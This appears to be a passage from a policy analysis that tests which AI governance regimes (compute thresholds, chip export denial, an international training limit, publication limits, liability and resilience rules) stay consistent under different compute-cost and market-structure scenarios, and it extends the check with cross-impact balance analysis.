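The international limit depends on research limits, and a proposal by MIRI researchers shows why. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less compute than DeepSeek used to train R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

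At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size would pose little threat when the agreement starts. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, though, after three years the same cluster could match the result of that run in 68 days. If research limits slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, it would still need about 18 months. Both of these later runs would be illegal without approval, but inspectors wouldn't be watching the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new ways of developing AI could make their proposal less effective.

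### The number of leaders and regulation

| | One dominant | A few | Many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds on developers | Conditional on the government enforcing rules against a company it depends on | Consistent: regulators can examine each developer closely | Conditional on regulators being able to review hundreds of models from many countries |
| Denial of chips | Consistent: denial helps to preserve the lead | Consistent: the US already does this | Conditional on all the leaders being in countries that can buy chips |
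| International limit | Conditional on the leading state giving up its lead | Consistent: two governments can bind most of the leaders | Conditional on dozens of states joining or yielding to pressure |
| Use, liability and resilience | Consistent: defences don't depend on who built the model | Consistent: courts can identify the suppliers | Consistent: defences still work, though liability is harder to enforce |
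| Limits on publication | Consistent: only one developer has anything to withhold | Conditional on the US and China both restraining their developers | Inconsistent: a single release defeats the purpose |

The number of leaders matters most for rules that need agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China paused together but didn't enforce the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Barnett expects agreement to become harder as AI development spreads to more countries. He cites the START treaties, under which the US and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, but those treaties had only two parties.

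Limits on publication weaken fastest as the number of leading developers grows. If each leader independently has a 5% chance each year of publishing a dangerous method, the chance that at least one does so within the year is 23% with five leaders and 92% with fifty. The 5% is arbitrary, but for any constant chance, publication becomes more likely as the number of leaders grows.

Rules on use, liability and resilience are compatible with any number of leaders, partly because their aims are more limited. They don't try to stop anyone from having a capable model, so the spread of such models doesn't undermine them as it undermines chip denial. But where no good defence exists, they can still leave people unprotected.

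### How many combinations survive

Of the 39 pairs, 18 are consistent, 17 conditional and 4 inconsistent. A lenient reading, which discards only the combinations that contain an inconsistent pair, leaves 32 of the 45 combinations. A strict reading, which keeps only those in which all three pairs are consistent, leaves 8. The table shows how many of the five regimes remain in each setting.

| | One dominant | A few | Many |
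| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costly lead, costly copy | 3 strict, 5 lenient | 4 strict, 5 lenient | None |
| Costly lead, cheap copy | 0 strict, 5 lenient | 1 strict, 5 lenient | 0 strict, 4 lenient |
| Cheap lead | 0 strict, 3 lenient | 0 strict, 3 lenient | 0 strict, 2 lenient |

Seven of the eight combinations that survive the strict test assume that copying is expensive. Compute rules work as intended under that assumption, but it fits the efficiency measurements less well than *costly lead, cheap copy* does. Under *costly lead, cheap copy*, the only combination that survives the strict test has a few leaders and rules on use, liability and resilience. Every compute-based regime under that condition depends on some further favorable condition.

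The lenient reading rules out few combinations, so it helps to count the conditional pairs in each one that remains. The international limit and the rules on use each appear in eight remaining combinations, but the limit's eight contain 15 conditional pairs in total, while the eight with rules on use contain seven. A government that chose the limit would be relying on about twice as many conditions, although it would also gain more if they were met.

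The combinations aren't equally probable, so eight of the 45 surviving doesn't mean that 18% of futures are orderly.

### What changes if a few judgements change

Each judgement about compute needs and the number of leaders affects five combinations, while each judgement about a regulatory regime affects three. A disagreement about market structure therefore changes the number of combinations that hold together more than a disagreement about a law does.

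Two of the conditional pairs under *costly lead, cheap copy* are especially open to dispute. A single company arguably can't dominate for years if others match its models within months, and marking that pair inconsistent would remove five combinations. However, measured lags start at public release, and a company could keep its best model to itself. Having many leaders also arguably contradicts a costly lead by definition, since most of them couldn't pay for the largest runs. Marking that pair inconsistent would remove four more combinations. It is conditional rather than inconsistent here only because leaders can stall, as they do in GO-Science's *Open Frontier*.

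Someone who thinks a threshold must cover followers would mark thresholds as inconsistent with cheap copying. Someone who expects a breakthrough to need only a few gaming chips would mark the international limit as inconsistent with *cheap lead*. Making all four changes reduces the lenient count from 32 to 19.

The strict count could also be disputed as too low. A government satisfied with early warning, a delay of some months and a limit lasting two or three years would mark thresholds, chip denial and the international limit as consistent with cheap copying. This would raise the strict count from 8 to 11, with all three additions in the position that most resembles 2026. Much of the disagreement about whether compute governance still works probably comes from disagreement about what it should achieve.

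### If the condition changes suddenly

The check treats each condition as lasting for years, but a breakthrough could quickly replace one with another. Suppose that in a world with a few leaders and cheap copying, a small research group publishes a training method that reaches Grok 4's level with a thousandth of the compute, 160 H100s for 90 days, and improves little with more. The condition is now *cheap lead*, and the number of combinations that survive the lenient version of the check falls from 14 to 8. The six that drop out are all those that rely on thresholds or chip denial. The order in which regimes fail depends on how quickly people can act on the news.

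Limits on publication fail first, on the day the method is published. A government can still prosecute the researchers, but it can't make the method secret again. Limits on weights also lose most of their value, since people can now train their own models.

Denying a country chips fails within weeks, because its large companies already have the engineers and the chips, and the training run takes only 14,400 chip-days. A company with 5,000 H100s could finish the run in about three days once it had the method working.

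Compute thresholds stop catching new developers within months, as these developers rent chips and finish their first training runs. Each run takes about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a two-hundredth of the American states'. Regulators still know who the original leaders are. The European Commission could designate the new models individually, which is practical for five models but probably not for five hundred. State legislatures would have to pass new laws to cover the new models.

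An international limit might last a few years, but only if it was in force before the breakthrough. A single permitted cluster of 16 H100s would take about two and a half years to finish the training run. Ten such clusters linked over the internet could in principle finish it in three months, and trials of distributed training suggest this is possible at small scale. If training took as little compute as Byrnes guesses for brain-like AI, one permitted cluster would need about five weeks. A government that began negotiating after the breakthrough would first have to find the chips, and the newcomers would have finished training by then.

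Liability weakens, because many of the newcomers would be hard to identify or unable to pay. Defences last longest, because they don't depend on anyone's chips. A country is left with the defences it has already built, such as DNA screening and quick software repairs, and those it can add before someone uses the new capability against it.

If the inventors kept the method secret, the rules would fail in a different order. Thresholds would fail first, because an unknown developer would be at the frontier without having crossed one. Chip denial would fail at that point only if the inventors worked in the denied country. Limits on publication would hold until the method leaked, and would be one of the few rules still worth enforcing.

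Rules that have failed may also remain in force. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that compute-based controls persist because they suit export-control agencies, which write rules as thresholds, enforce them by licensing shipments, and audit infrastructure. A licensing office could go on refusing shipments in line with its rules for years after those shipments stopped mattering. A gradual thousandfold gain, at threefold a year, would take about six years, which would at least give governments time to notice and strengthen their defences.

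### What comparing pairs leaves out

Some combinations pass every pairwise test but still make no sense. One example is *cheap lead*, one dominant developer and an international limit. Each pair is conditional, so the combination passes under the lenient reading. But the developer dominates only if it keeps its method secret, and the limit works only if inspectors can find out what researchers are doing. These conditions contradict each other, because inspectors who found that out would learn the secret.

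Pairwise checks also show only that two outcomes are compatible, not that one helps cause the other. This matters because regulation changes both the compute needed and the number of leaders. A table of compatible pairs also can't represent feedback loops, such as one that Barnett maps among his 15 pathways. In that loop, a state's refusal of verification can cause research restrictions to fail, which can lead to a new and cheaper way of building AI, which makes refusals of verification a bigger problem.

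Cross-impact balance analysis can. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed it in 2001 and published it in 2006. Experts score how strongly each outcome promotes or hinders each outcome of every other uncertainty, usually from −3 to +3. For any combination z, the analyst adds up the scores that each possible outcome receives. The combination is consistent if, for every uncertainty j, the chosen outcome scores at least as high as every alternative l:

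Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

Here Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the influence of uncertainty i's chosen outcome on outcome l of uncertainty j. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) gives the example of five acquaintances who influence one another's opinions. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 243 combinations, and only two are consistent.

Two outcomes can influence each other to different degrees, so the full version of the check above would need 78 scores instead of 39. A smaller version is enough to show the effect of feedback. It keeps compute needs and the number of leaders but reduces regulation to whether governments limit publication. Each row shows the influence of one outcome on the others, and the scores are again illustrative.

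| | Costly copy | Cheap copy | Cheap lead | One | Few | Many | Limits | No limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costly lead, costly copy | – | – | – | +1 | +2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Costly lead, cheap copy | – | – | – | −1 | +2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Cheap lead | – | – | – | −1 | −1 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| One dominant | +1 | 0 | −1 | – | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| A few | 0 | +1 | −1 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
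| Many | −2 | 0 | +2 | – | – | – | −2 | +2 |
| Limits on publication | +2 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | – | – |
| No limits | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | – | – |

The scores are based on assumptions, for example that cheap copying makes governments somewhat more inclined to limit publication (+1), that such limits make copying considerably harder (+2), and that many developers with small budgets will look for methods that need little compute (+2).

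The present position is roughly a few leaders, cheap copying and no limits on publication. Compute needs score −1 for costly copy, +2 for cheap copy and −1 for cheap lead, so copying stays cheap. The number of leaders also stays the same. But regulation scores +1 for limits and −1 for none, so governments adopt limits. Costly copy then scores +2 and cheap copy 0, so copying becomes costly. The resulting combination of a few leaders, costly copying and limits is consistent and doesn't change further.

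Only three of the 18 combinations are consistent. Two combine costly copying with limits on publication, one with a single leader and the other with a few. The third combines *cheap lead* with many leaders and no limits. The combination of a few leaders, cheap copying and limits on publication passes the pairwise check under certain conditions, but in the cross-impact version it is only a stage on the way to another combination.

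The analyst can also add a shock. If a breakthrough forces the condition to *cheap lead* in the world with a few leaders and limits on publication, the scores favour many leaders and no limits in the next step. This new combination persists after the analyst stops forcing the condition, so a temporary shock has a permanent effect. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses shocks similarly to test whether consistent scenarios between 2025 and 2050 hold up when the world departs from the experts' scores.

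Scores may also change over time. Limits on publication might hinder copying this year but do nothing once a method is widely known. Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, proposes a separate set of scores for each period. For each period, the analyst picks the consistent combination reached from the most starting points, then links these combinations into a chain. Zhao acknowledges that the chain can jump from a very good world to a very bad one, so someone has to decide which jumps are believable.

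Cross-impact scores are at least as subjective as pairwise judgements, and changing a single judgement can change the result. If limits on publication have no effect on compute needs, perhaps because developers abroad keep publishing, the three scores for that influence become zero. The world with a few leaders then settles into cheap copying with ineffective limits.
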